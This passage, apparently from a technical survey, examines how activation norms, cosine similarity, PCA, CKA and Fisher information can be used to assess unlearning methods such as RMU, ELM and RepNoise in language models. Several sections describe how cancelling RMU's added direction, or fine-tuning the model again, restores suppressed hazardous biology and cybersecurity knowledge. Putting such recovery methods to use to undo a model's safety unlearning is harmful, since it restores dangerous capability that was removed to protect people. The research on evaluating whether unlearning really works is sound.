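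Length still has an effect because the model adds each block's output to the vector itself, not to the rescaled copy. Suppose the next block adds (−4, 3). The original vector becomes (−1, 7), a turn of 45°, while the doubled vector becomes (2, 11), a turn of 27°. Doubling a vector therefore halves the size of everything later layers add, relative to the vector.

The later layers can't easily compensate. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that a layer receives no information about the length of an individual token's vector, so it can match the size of its output only to the average token. That output is too small to change an unusually long vector as much as usual. If unlearning adds a long random vector at an early layer, the layers above may therefore be unable to overwrite it. Doubling the vector after the last layer, however, would not affect the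 next-token probabilities, because the model normalizes the vector before computing them.

### Norms grow with depth

Norms usually increase from layer to layer because each layer adds to the same vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the growth for a simple case in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. These vectors are on average at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. After *L* layers, the expected squared length of the sum is *L*, so its length is about √*L*.

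By this estimate, the norm is 2 at layer 4 and 8 at layer 64. An increase of 2 would double the norm at layer 4 but raise it by only 25% at layer 64, so the comparison uses a ratio instead of a difference.

Growth in real models does not follow the square root exactly. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, the norm grows faster when a layer's output points partly in the same direction as the existing vector, which is likely, since the layer computes its output from that vector. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured norms in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The residual stream grew rapidly, while individual layers' outputs grew more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

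The architecture also matters, so a norm of 50 at layer 20 can be ordinary in one model and extreme in another. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth in norms across layers well known in transformers that normalize before each block, and lists several designs that limit it. A newer design, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), divides the running sum by the square root of the number of blocks that have contributed to it. This keeps the norm roughly constant if the contributions are independent and equally large.

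Growth with depth can also make a change appear to fade. In the simple model above, the original vector has length √8, or 2.8, after eight layers. Suppose unlearning adds an extra vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The length rises to √(8 + 25), or 5.7, which is 2.0 times the original. If the later layers add the same amounts as before, the lengths after 64 layers are 8 and √(64 + 25), or 9.4, and the ratio has fallen to 1.2. The extra vector is still there in full, but it makes up a smaller share of the total, so it may well do less harm. A ratio that returns towards 1 therefore does not show that later layers have removed the extra vector.

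### A few very large values

Some tokens have norms more than a hundred times those of their neighbours. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few individual numbers in the residual stream cause this. They call a number a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of Llama-2-7B, only four of about 40,000 values met this definition. The largest value was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

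These values always occur in the same few dimensions (1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B). They appear suddenly after layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Mao and colleagues traced them in six other models to a single early feed-forward block.

Massive activations also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model's accuracy on five tasks stayed at 68.9% when Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, but fell to 36.8% when they set them to zero. These values are necessary for the model's performance, but they work as constants and carry almost no information about the prompt.

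They can still dominate an average norm. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, with a norm of 2,622 for the first and 20 for each of the others. The average is 46. If unlearning doubles the norms of the 99 ordinary tokens, the average rises to 66, only 1.43 times the original. If it instead halves only the first token's norm, the average falls to 33, or 0.72 times the original, which looks like a general decline even though the other 99 norms have not changed. Averaging the vectors before taking the norm does not avoid the problem, because the single value of 2,622 still contributes 26 to the average vector.

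It helps to compute the ratio for each token and then take the median. In the first case, 99 ratios are 2 and one is 1, so the median is 2. In the second case, the median is 1.

The starting token is best reported separately. It can't attend to later tokens, so if all prompts begin with the same marker, its vector is identical for forget-set and unrelated prompts and can't show disruption triggered by the topic. However, a large fall in its norm would be a warning of broad damage, because setting the massive activations to zero severely damaged the models that Sun and colleagues tested.

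Leaving out the starting token does not always exclude massive activations. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at that token, but in Llama-2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B, from which Zephyr-7B was developed, they can occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of". A prompt's last token is often punctuation or a line break, so measuring only that token may still include a massive activation.

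Mao and colleagues use the share of a vector's squared length that comes from each dimension, which can identify the affected tokens. For the vector (3, 4), the shares are 9/25 and 16/25, or 36% and 64%. If a token has one value of 2,622 and a length of 20 across all its other dimensions, that one value accounts for more than 99.99% of the squared length. Unlearning could rearrange all the other dimensions of such a token without visibly changing its norm.

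### What the ratio misses and what it exaggerates

In real models too, the norm ratio can stay near 1 despite a large change of direction. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) ran the same test prompts through the reasoning model QwQ before and after unlearning. It measured how far the activations extended along the direction that separated two versions of the prompts in the original model. At layer 56, the average for one version went from +176 to −171. If the other components of the vector stayed the same, its length would barely change, since the squares of 176 and −171 are almost equal. The norm ratio would then be close to 1 despite a nearly complete reversal along that direction. A later section describes measures of direction, which can detect such a reversal.

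A ratio far from 1 can also make a change look larger than it is. If a vector becomes longer without changing direction, the only effect is that later layers have less influence, and the model's answers may hardly change. A high ratio on forget-set prompts is therefore a reason to read the model's answers to those prompts, but it is not by itself evidence of incoherence.

A ratio below 1 also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. One method allowed only updates that shrink activations, and the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* lists it among the methods that failed to produce robust unlearning.

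### Controls for a norm comparison

Any further training can change norms, even if it isn't meant to remove anything. One cause is weight decay, a standard setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. McClendon and colleagues continued training a small model from a point where its activations were near their largest. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median activation size fell by 11% over the period they compared. It fell by 18% when they also lowered the learning rate over time, and it kept rising when they removed weight decay. Unlearning runs are usually much shorter, so the effect may be smaller, but a ratio of 0.9 could come from the training settings alone.

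The best control is to fine-tune the original model on harmless text with the same number of steps, learning rate, weight decay and trainable layers as the unlearning run. The norm ratios of this control model show how much change to expect from training alone. A second control, ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set, shows how much change comes from further exposure to the topic. If the unlearned model's ratio on forget-set prompts is 1.3 and both controls stay near 1, the unlearning objective is the likely cause.

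A retrained model, where one exists, can serve as another reference. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses one this way for a different internal measure. It copies the retrained model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and records how much less probable the forgotten answers become. It then repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's activations and expresses the effect at each layer as a fraction of the retrained model's effect. Researchers could similarly check whether the unlearned model's norm ratio at each layer matches the retrained model's.

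Comparing activation sizes works best when both models start from the same weights, as in TOFU. Models trained from different random starting points can differ for reasons unrelated to the data. For example, McClendon and colleagues found that the three dimensions with the largest values were completely different in three training runs of Pythia-410M.

The spread of norms across prompts matters as much as the average. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, compared the whole distribution of norms before and after unlearning. The original norms clustered around 100, while the altered ones had a long tail that reached 1,000. If 5% of the norms were 1,000 and the rest stayed at 100, the mean would be 145 and the median would still be 100. Neither figure would show that a small share of the norms had grown tenfold.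 In a language model, this pattern could mean that only some forget-set prompts trigger the disruption.

A useful report gives the median ratio for each group of prompts at each layer, with a range such as the 5th to the 95th percentile. The range should describe variation between prompts, not between tokens, because tokens in the same prompt influence each other and so aren't independent measurements. Results can then be judged against the fine-tuned control. If the control's ratios vary between 0.95 and 1.05 from prompt to prompt, a median of 1.04 on the forget set is within the ordinary range, while a median of 1.3 is well outside it.

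## What activation norms have shown about RMU, ELM and RepNoise

RMU trains the model to produce activations with a set norm and direction on forget-set text. This makes the norms unusually high, and it also makes the output incoherent because the later layers cannot turn those activations into a sensible answer. ELM also disturbs activations on the target, but mainly in the early layers. RepNoise leaves the norms almost unchanged, yet its output on the target is as poor as RMU's.

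### The RMU loss

RMU works at one chosen layer and minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = mean over the forget set of ‖*h*ᵤ − *c*·*u*‖² + α × mean over the retain set of ‖*h*ᵤ − *h*ₒ‖²

*h*ᵤ and *h*ₒ are the activation vectors of the unlearned and original models, *u* is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and *c* and α are settings. The first term pulls every forget-set activation towards *c*·*u*, a vector of length *c*. The second term keeps retain-set activations close to the original model's. For Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 with *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and trained only layers 5, 6 and 7.

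The random direction *u* never contains negative numbers, because RMU draws each number uniformly from between 0 and 1 before scaling the vector to length 1. Two vectors drawn this way are typically about 41° apart, whereas vectors with random signs would be almost at right angles.

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry that used a variant of RMU on the OLMo models, describes the first term of the loss as increasing the activation norm in a fixed random direction. This is accurate only if *c* is larger than the original norm. If an activation starts with a norm of 20 and *c* is 6.5, the term pushes the activation toward a shorter vector.

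### Why one setting does not suit every layer

Dang and colleagues kept *c* at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31 in turn. In layers 3 to 10, the norms of forget-set activations started below 6.5 and rose towards it during training, and WMDP scores fell. From layer 11 on, the norms started above 6.5 and did not change, and RMU had little effect on WMDP scores.

The longer activations probably did not shrink because the three trained layers can only add to the residual stream vector that reaches them. They can lengthen it in one direction by adding the same vector for every forget-set text, but to shorten it to *c*·*u*, they would have to cancel what earlier layers added, which differs from text to text.

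Unlearning at deeper layers may also require a larger change to the activations. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to an early activation in three models that had not undergone unlearning, and measured how much each later layer's output changed relative to its original size. The change was smaller in deeper layers, which is consistent with norms growing with depth.

In tests on Zephyr-7B, raising *c* aligned forget-set activations more closely with *u* and lowered WMDP scores faster, but it also caused a significant drop in MMLU scores.

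Their solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces *c* with β times the length of the same text's activation in the original model, so the target is β times as long as the original activation whichever layer is used. The table compares the two rules for three invented activations.

| Original norm | RMU target, *c* = 6.5 | Norm ratio at the target | Adaptive RMU target, β = 5 | Norm ratio at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
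| 2 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 5 |

At layer 7, Adaptive RMU with β = 5 scored 23.7% on WMDP biology and 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 28.8% and 56.8% for RMU. The gain was larger in layers 11 to 31, where Adaptive RMU's average accuracy was 15.6% lower than RMU's on biology and 9.6% lower on cybersecurity. Dang and colleagues still had to try several values of β, but they no longer had to search for *c* separately at every layer.

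A norm ratio near 5 in an Adaptive RMU model therefore shows only that training reached its target, not whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

RMU may also be hard to tune because its effect depends on the original norm. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that on Llama-3-8B, most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. Setting *c* below the original norm could leave the model unaffected, while setting it far above could cause the harm. Gandikota and colleagues used *c* = 6.5 in all their RMU runs on WMDP, although the same length can be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another.

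Advice about which layers to disturb does not transfer easily either. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tested layers 11, 22 and 33 with *c* at 0, 1 and 5. It found that disturbing the deepest layer made unlearning unstable, and it recommends the middle layers. In Zephyr-7B, most of the middle layers were already too deep for *c* = 6.5. The paper also found that RMU's effects on forgetting and on retained performance followed similar trends, as they do with gradient ascent. It suggests that mapping activations to pure noise can require excessively large changes to the weights.

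### From a fixed activation to gibberish

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains what happens when RMU's training succeeds completely and every forget-set token has the same activation at the trained layer. In its example, the model should forget that a person's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. The later layers receive the same input whether the question is about the father or the mother, so the model has to answer both questions the same way, perhaps with the same occupation or with no answer.

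Dang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They assume that each forget-set activation equals *c*·*u* plus a small random error. The model's logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities, are then a fixed set of numbers plus a random part that depends on the error, and the prompt no longer determines them. The researchers expected this to lower the model's confidence, which they measured by the maximum logit, the highest score any token receives.

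To test the prediction, they gave Zephyr-7B and its RMU version 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, had each model generate 30 tokens, and recorded the maximum logit at every step. The RMU model's values clustered around a lower peak, while the original's were more widely spread.

A lower maximum logit does not always mean lower confidence, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 5 give the first a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 5 and 0. The entropy of the next-token probabilities would measure confidence more directly.

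Incoherent models can also be very confident. Chen and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognize unlearned models, found that NPO models tended to have low entropy and a high maximum probability, even though their answers had deteriorated, including on unrelated prompts. Low confidence is therefore typical of RMU's kind of disruption but not of damaged models in general.

The fixed activation also helps explain why the automated prompt search in the first section failed against RMU. That attack estimates how much each possible change to the prompt would help, then tries the most promising ones. If the activation at layer 7 stays close to *c*·*u* whatever the prompt contains, every change appears to make almost no difference, so the search can't identify which ones to try. In that case, RMU's resistance to this attack comes from the disruption and is not evidence that the knowledge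 is gone.

### Cancelling the added vector

In the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, activations at the last token of hazardous prompts stay similar to the original model's through the first layers. At the output of layer 7, where the loss was applied, they change sharply in direction and their norms increase greatly. When asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the model writes "The" and a series of line breaks.

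Researchers can test whether the added vector causes the gibberish by cancelling it. They run the same hazardous prompts through both models, average the differences between the last-token activations, and scale the result to length 1. This gives an estimate *û* of the direction that RMU added. They then run the unlearned model again and remove the part of every activation that lies along *û*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *û*) *û*

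Suppose the original activation is (3, 4, 0) and unlearning adds 20 to the third component. The vector becomes (3, 4, 20), and its length rises from 5 to 20.6. Because the next block rescales its input, the original components reach it at about a quarter of their usual size. Setting the third component back to zero restores both the length and the input to the next block.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that removing a single direction from all intermediate activations recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, the procedure uses one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. With both removed, the activation norms look similar to the original model's and the answers are mostly coherent again. The WMDP scores also rise, closing about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on biology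 and about 45% on cybersecurity. Based on the scores Gandikota and colleagues measured for the same two models, this would raise biology from 30.5% to about 55% and cybersecurity from 27.3% to about 35%.

Changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than comparing norms. The added vector caused most of the incoherence and a large part of the drop in score, so that part of the drop came from disruption rather than removal of the capability.

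The recovery also shows that RMU had not fully reached its target. If every activation had been exactly *c*·*u*, cancelling that direction would have left no information for the later layers. The trained layers seem to have added a large vector to the original content rather than replacing it. The error term that Dang and colleagues treat as small and random must therefore contain much of the model's knowledge.

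*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines a variant of RMU called Random Steering Vector, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector. RMU's own target does not include the original activation.

### What the unrecovered part leaves open

A model can become coherent again without regaining the knowledge. After the two directions were cancelled, the model answered the question about influenza fluently but said that no such mutation was known, whereas the original model had named one.

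One possible explanation for such gaps is that feed-forward neurons that respond to hazardous text now write the added vector to the residual stream instead of their earlier contributions. RMU's training changed what feed-forward neurons write but not what activates them. Cancelling the vector would then remove that output without restoring the earlier contributions. Preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

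The procedure could also account for part of the gap. The estimate *û* is an average over a limited set of prompts, so cancelling it may leave some of the disturbance in place. Cancelling a direction also deletes whatever the original model had stored along it. Applying the same cancellation to the original model would measure this loss.

For these reasons, the 71% is best read as a minimum for how much of the lost biology performance was recoverable. The other 29% may be gone, or it may need a different intervention. (The section on recovery tests covers a 2026 replication on Llama-3.)

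*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses RMU's changes because the training signal from its loss has large components along the principal directions, those in which the model's activations vary most. It proposes a version of RMU that concentrates the changes in the remaining directions.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* also suggests that RMU removes knowledge only partly. The paper's unlearning score ranges from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (the level of a retrained model), and a threshold of 0.77 best separates models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. On TOFU, the selected RMU model scored 0.667, which is below this threshold and close to NPO's 0.619.

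That figure could overstate how much knowledge RMU removed. If the activations copied into the original model contain a large random vector, they may disrupt that model too, even if they still contain the knowledge. The paper acknowledges a related problem, that its score cannot distinguish between perfect unlearning and activations that have moved too far.

### Whether the added direction matters

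The first version of the WMDP paper described RMU's predecessor, CUT, which used a meaningful direction instead of a random one. CUT computed the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a topic, then trained the model to add a multiple of this difference to its activations on forget-set text. On Zephyr-7B, CUT reached 29.3% on WMDP biology and 57.0% on MMLU, while RMU reached 31.2% and 57.1%. The meaningful direction brought no clear advantage, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

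*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tested the same question more directly in a small model, gemma-2-2b-it. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. The paper set features linked to the target to large negative values, which adds a large vector to the residual stream. Unlearning worked just as well with the vectors of randomly chosen features, so the size of the disturbance seems to have mattered more than its direction in this model.

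The direction can still affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models unlearned the WMDP topics and became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Two RMU models with the same norm ratio can therefore have different side effects.

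### RMU, ELM and RepNoise on the same model

Gandikota and colleagues measured forget-set activation norms in every layer of Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, ELM and RepNoise. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer to a WMDP question from the activations at one layer. An accurate probe shows that the answer is available at that layer, even if the model does not give it.

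The table sets these findings beside scores from earlier sections.

| Method | Norms in early layers | Norms in later layers | Probe accuracy | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| RMU | Disturbed | Disturbed | Low in all layers | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| ELM | Disturbed | Back to the original level from the middle layers | Low in all layers | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| RepNoise | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Partly retained, mainly on cybersecurity | 53.3 | 25.0 |

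The difference between RMU and ELM likely comes from their losses. For forget-set text, RMU's loss depends only on the activation at one layer, so it doesn't penalise problems in later layers. ELM's loss depends on the model's final token predictions, which favours activations that the later layers can still process. The depth of the edit can't explain the difference, since ELM trains layers 4 to 7 and the released RMU model's disturbance also begins at layer 7.

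Activation norms grow with depth, so any added vector becomes a smaller share of the total. This alone may explain part of ELM's return to normal.

Gandikota and colleagues hypothesize that the disturbed activation norms in RMU's later layers harm its fluency. Their results give this mixed support. ELM fits the hypothesis, since it has ordinary late norms and writes better text than RMU. But RepNoise also has ordinary late norms, and its text is as poor as RMU's, so a model can lose its fluency without any large change in norms.

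The cancellation experiment also does not show whether the length of RMU's activations causes the incoherence, because removing RMU's vector changes their direction as well as their length. To isolate length, researchers could shrink the activations back to their original norm without changing their direction. If the answers stayed incoherent, direction would be the main cause. The version of ELM trained without its fluency term would be another useful case, since it writes gibberish even though its loss does not train the model to produce longer activations.

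### RepNoise as a counterexample

Of the three methods, RepNoise changed Zephyr-7B's activation norms the least but caused the largest fall on MMLU. It also lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 7.3 to 6.6, while RMU and ELM both stayed above 7. On WMDP biology, RepNoise and ELM both scored 29.7%.

The contrast is clearest on the target topic, where activation norms on forget-set text look ordinary but the R-PPL of the model's answers to WMDP questions is about four times the original model's. The MMLU result is less direct evidence against norms as a test, because MMLU questions are unrelated to the forget set and the norms of their activations may have changed. Measuring norms on unrelated prompts as well would show whether norms also fail to detect the broad damage.

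RepNoise trains activations on harmful text to resemble random noise, yet their norms stay ordinary. One possible explanation is that the noise is as long as the activation it replaces, which would keep the norm ratio at 1 even though the content is gone. Gandikota and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that RepNoise changes the model less aggressively. Its cybersecurity score of 37.7%, well above the roughly 27% for RMU and ELM, supports their explanation. A large change in the activations' direction would support the first.

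### Why low probe accuracy did not settle the question

Li and colleagues also used linear probes on CUT. They trained each probe on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half, and accuracy was only slightly better than chance in every layer. They concluded that CUT does more than superficially hide the information. Gandikota and colleagues likewise took low probe accuracy as a sign that RMU and ELM had erased knowledge effectively.

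The cancellation experiment casts doubt on this reading for RMU. Probes found little in any layer of the released Zephyr-7B model, but cancelling the added direction restored most of its lost biology performance. The layers before the edit may not have computed the answer yet, while the layers after it receive activations too disturbed for them to compute it. A probe would then find no answer in any layer, even though the weights needed to produce one were still largely intact.

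### Changes on unrelated prompts

Activation norms on hazardous prompts can't show whether RMU changes activations on other text. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues had each model write 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions and recorded its activations as it wrote. They measured how far the activations extended along the direction in which they varied most, rather than their norms.

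In RMU models, the final activations, taken after the last normalization, showed no obvious shift, but activations inside the edited layers did. The shift was slight in Zephyr-7B, clearer in Llama-3.1-8B and strongest in Yi-34B, where it appeared in layers 13, 14 and 15. An NPO version of Llama-3.1-8B did show a pronounced shift in its final activations.

This measure does not show the change at the last layer, although the classifiers described earlier could recognize RMU models from their final activations. Each model wrote its own answers, so some of the shift may come from differences in the text.

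### Distance moved as an alternative to length

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a related measure, drift, on models whose correct diagnosis was known. Drift is the length of the difference between the original and new activation vectors, divided by the length of the original. It can detect a change of direction that the norm ratio misses. For example, if a vector turns from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the norm ratio is 1 but the drift is 7.07/5, or 1.41.

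The test used invented people, each with a birth city. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the cities of some of them, then made the models unlearn part of that group, the forget set. Other invented people served as controls because no model had learned about them. Under the rule being tested, a change counted as specific to the forget set if drift there was at least 1.5 times the drift on the controls.

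The table shows the results for Qwen3. LEACE is a mathematical procedure that removes all the information about a concept that a linear probe could use. In the suppressed model, unlearning could change only the last of 28 blocks, so the facts were certainly still present in the earlier blocks.

| Case | What is known about the facts | Drift ratio | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | No longer readable by a linear probe | 1.45 at blocks 14 and 19, 1.56 to 1.83 from block 21 | Specific only in the upper blocks |
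| Suppressed model | Intact in the lower 27 blocks | 1.60 at the last block | Specific |
| RMU | Not known in advance | 2.9 to 3.4 | Specific |
| NPO | Not known in advance | 1.04 to 1.24 | Not specific |

As a test of removal, the rule failed in both cases where the answer was known. It rejected LEACE in part of the network and accepted a model that still held the facts. On GPT-2, it rejected LEACE at every layer. As Kaleem puts it, the ratio measures how far activations moved, not whether their information changed.

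RMU's high ratio is expected from its design. Kaleem set the target length to 3.5 times the average token norm at block 21, so the objective included a large movement on forget-set prompts. The ratio confirms that the disturbance depends on the topic, which makes it useful for recognizing this kind of disruption. NPO's ratio is low because it moved activations almost as far for people the model had never learned about as on forget-set prompts, which suggests a more general change.

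### When RMU changes only the first token

Kaleem's first attempts with RMU on GPT-2 show that very large activation norms can distort training as well as measurement. The first token's activation had a norm of about 3,000, compared with about 87 for other tokens. RMU's loss squares the distance to the target, so if the target has a small norm, one first token adds about as much to the loss as 1,200 ordinary tokens. Almost all of the training went into moving that one activation. The model still answered every forget-set question correctly, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose.

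Leaving the first token out of the loss solved that problem, but accuracy on the forget set stayed at 99%. The forget-set and retain-set prompts used the same sentence templates, so the two parts of the loss worked against each other on the same words.

Kaleem then applied the forget term only to the last token of the prompt and the answer. This still failed on GPT-2 but worked on Qwen3 after 1,000 steps. For a model trained this way, norms are best measured at the last token, because the training targets only a couple of tokens in each prompt.

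## Measures of direction and structure inside the model

The norm ratio can miss a change in the direction of the activation vectors. Other measures compare these directions, the relationships between activations for different texts, or the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights. Like norms, they measure how much the model changed internally, and a large change may not remove any knowledge. The Unlearning Depth Score instead tests whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's activations.

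### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If unlearning turns (3, 4) into (4, −3), the product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 even though the norm ratio is 1.

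The cosine and the norm ratio *r* together determine drift, the measure that Kaleem tested:

drift² = 1 + *r*² − 2*r* · cos(*h*ᵤ, *h*ₒ)

A drift of 1 can come from a vector that doubled in length without turning, or from one that turned by 60° without changing length. Doubling the length may hardly affect the answer, while the turn changes the input to every later block. Reporting the ratio and the cosine separately distinguishes the two cases.

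Massive activations also distort the cosine. Suppose a token has one value of 2,622 and its other values together have a length of 20. If unlearning reversed the sign of all the other values, the cosine would still be 0.9999.

A low cosine is weak evidence of removal. The MLP Breaking method trains the feed-forward blocks so that their outputs on forget-set text are at right angles to the original outputs. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 27.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%, which was chosen to share as little information as possible with the first part. Accuracy returned to 55.8%, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the change of direction.

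### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variation, and PC2 is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to PC1. Researchers run a set of texts through a model and compute the components separately for each layer's activations.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measures PCA similarity, the cosine between the first principal component (PC1) of the original model and that of the unlearned model at the same layer. A value near 1 means that the main direction of variation has stayed the same, and a value near 0 means that it has turned by about 90°. The paper interprets −1 as a reversal. However, PCA determines only a line, and software may return either of the line's two directions, so −1 can also mean no change.

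PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved. The researchers project both models' activations onto the original model's PC1 and PC2 and average them over the texts. The distance at layer ℓ is

*d*(ℓ) = √( (change in PC1)² + (change in PC2)² )

and the mean PCA distance is the average of *d*(ℓ) over all layers. If the average activation moves from (10, 2) to (13, 6) in these coordinates, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Zero means no movement in this plane. There is no upper limit, and because the formula does not divide by the size of the activations, values from different models are not comparable.

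The distance also does not measure movement outside the plane of PC1 and PC2, and it can be small when different texts move in opposite directions and their movements cancel out.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests that the limit to two components matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent mostly changed the first few components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components, those with little variation. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

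recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. By the time one component had recovered 90%, another with a hundredth of its variance would have recovered only 2.3%. A mean PCA distance that returns to nearly zero therefore doesn't show that all of the model's activations have returned to their original values.

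Adding the paper's version of unlearning for the minor components to MLP Breaking and another safeguard lowered post-relearning accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 37.2% to 31.6%. A measure based on PC1 and PC2 could show little change in such a model, even though it was the most resistant to relearning.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models relate texts to each other. Researchers run the same texts through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and compute the product *a* · *b* for every pair of texts. This gives one table of products per model, *K*ₒ for the original and *K*ᵤ for the unlearned model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

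CKA = Tr(*K*ₒ*K*ᵤ) / √( Tr(*K*ₒ²) · Tr(*K*ᵤ²) )

Tr(*K*ₒ*K*ᵤ) is the sum of the products of matching entries. A CKA of 1 means the two models relate the texts in the same way, up to an overall scale, and a CKA of 0 means the two patterns have nothing in common.

For example, suppose four texts A, B, C and D have the original activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows three possible changes.

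| Change | Norm ratio | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four vectors turn by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four vectors double in length | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D moves to the same place as C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the later layers can no longer distinguish C from D. CKA falls, while the norm ratio stays at 1.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning representations, proves that rotating all activations together, or rescaling them by the same factor, leaves CKA at 1. It treats this as an advantage because ordinary training noise can also change norms. This invariance also helps when comparing separately trained models. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA detected the similarity between matching layers of networks trained from different random seeds, which several other measures had failed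 to do.

CKA's invariance to rotation is a weakness for diagnosing a broken model, because the later layers depend on information being in particular directions. If unlearning rotated all activations by 90° and the later layers did not adjust, the output could be nonsense while CKA stayed at 1.

CKA can also react strongly to a harmless change. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving the activation of a single input brought the CKA of two otherwise identical sets of activations close to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. In another experiment, CKA stayed high after removing principal components cut a model's accuracy by more than 15%. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the knowledge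 remains, and it is best judged against the CKA of a control model fine-tuned on harmless text.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a model's predictions depend on each weight. For weight *w*ᵢ, it is

*F*ᵢ = average over the texts of ( ∂ log *p* / ∂*w*ᵢ )²

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. The derivative describes how quickly log *p* changes when the weight changes slightly. If it is 2 on one text and 0 on another, *F*ᵢ is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. A high value means that the predictions are sensitive to the weight, and a value near zero means that small changes to it hardly matter.

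Researchers usually plot the values for all the weights in a layer as a histogram. If the histogram shifts towards zero after unlearning, the model's predictions on those texts have become less sensitive to its weights. This can indicate damage, but it does not show which knowledge the model has lost.

### Four outcomes of unlearning

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (ICML 2026) used these measures to study when forgetting can be reversed. Its main experiments used Yi-6B with research-paper abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics problems. It tested gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, training on random labels, and versions of gradient ascent and NPO that penalize changes to predictions on the retain set.

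Each model received either one unlearning request or a series of up to 100, applied one after another to the same model. For the series, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 3 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 3 × 10⁻⁵. After unlearning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model, usually on the forget set, to test whether its performance came back, a step they call relearning.

The paper sorts the outcomes by whether relearning restores performance and whether the collapse is catastrophic, meaning it extends well beyond the forget set.

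| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
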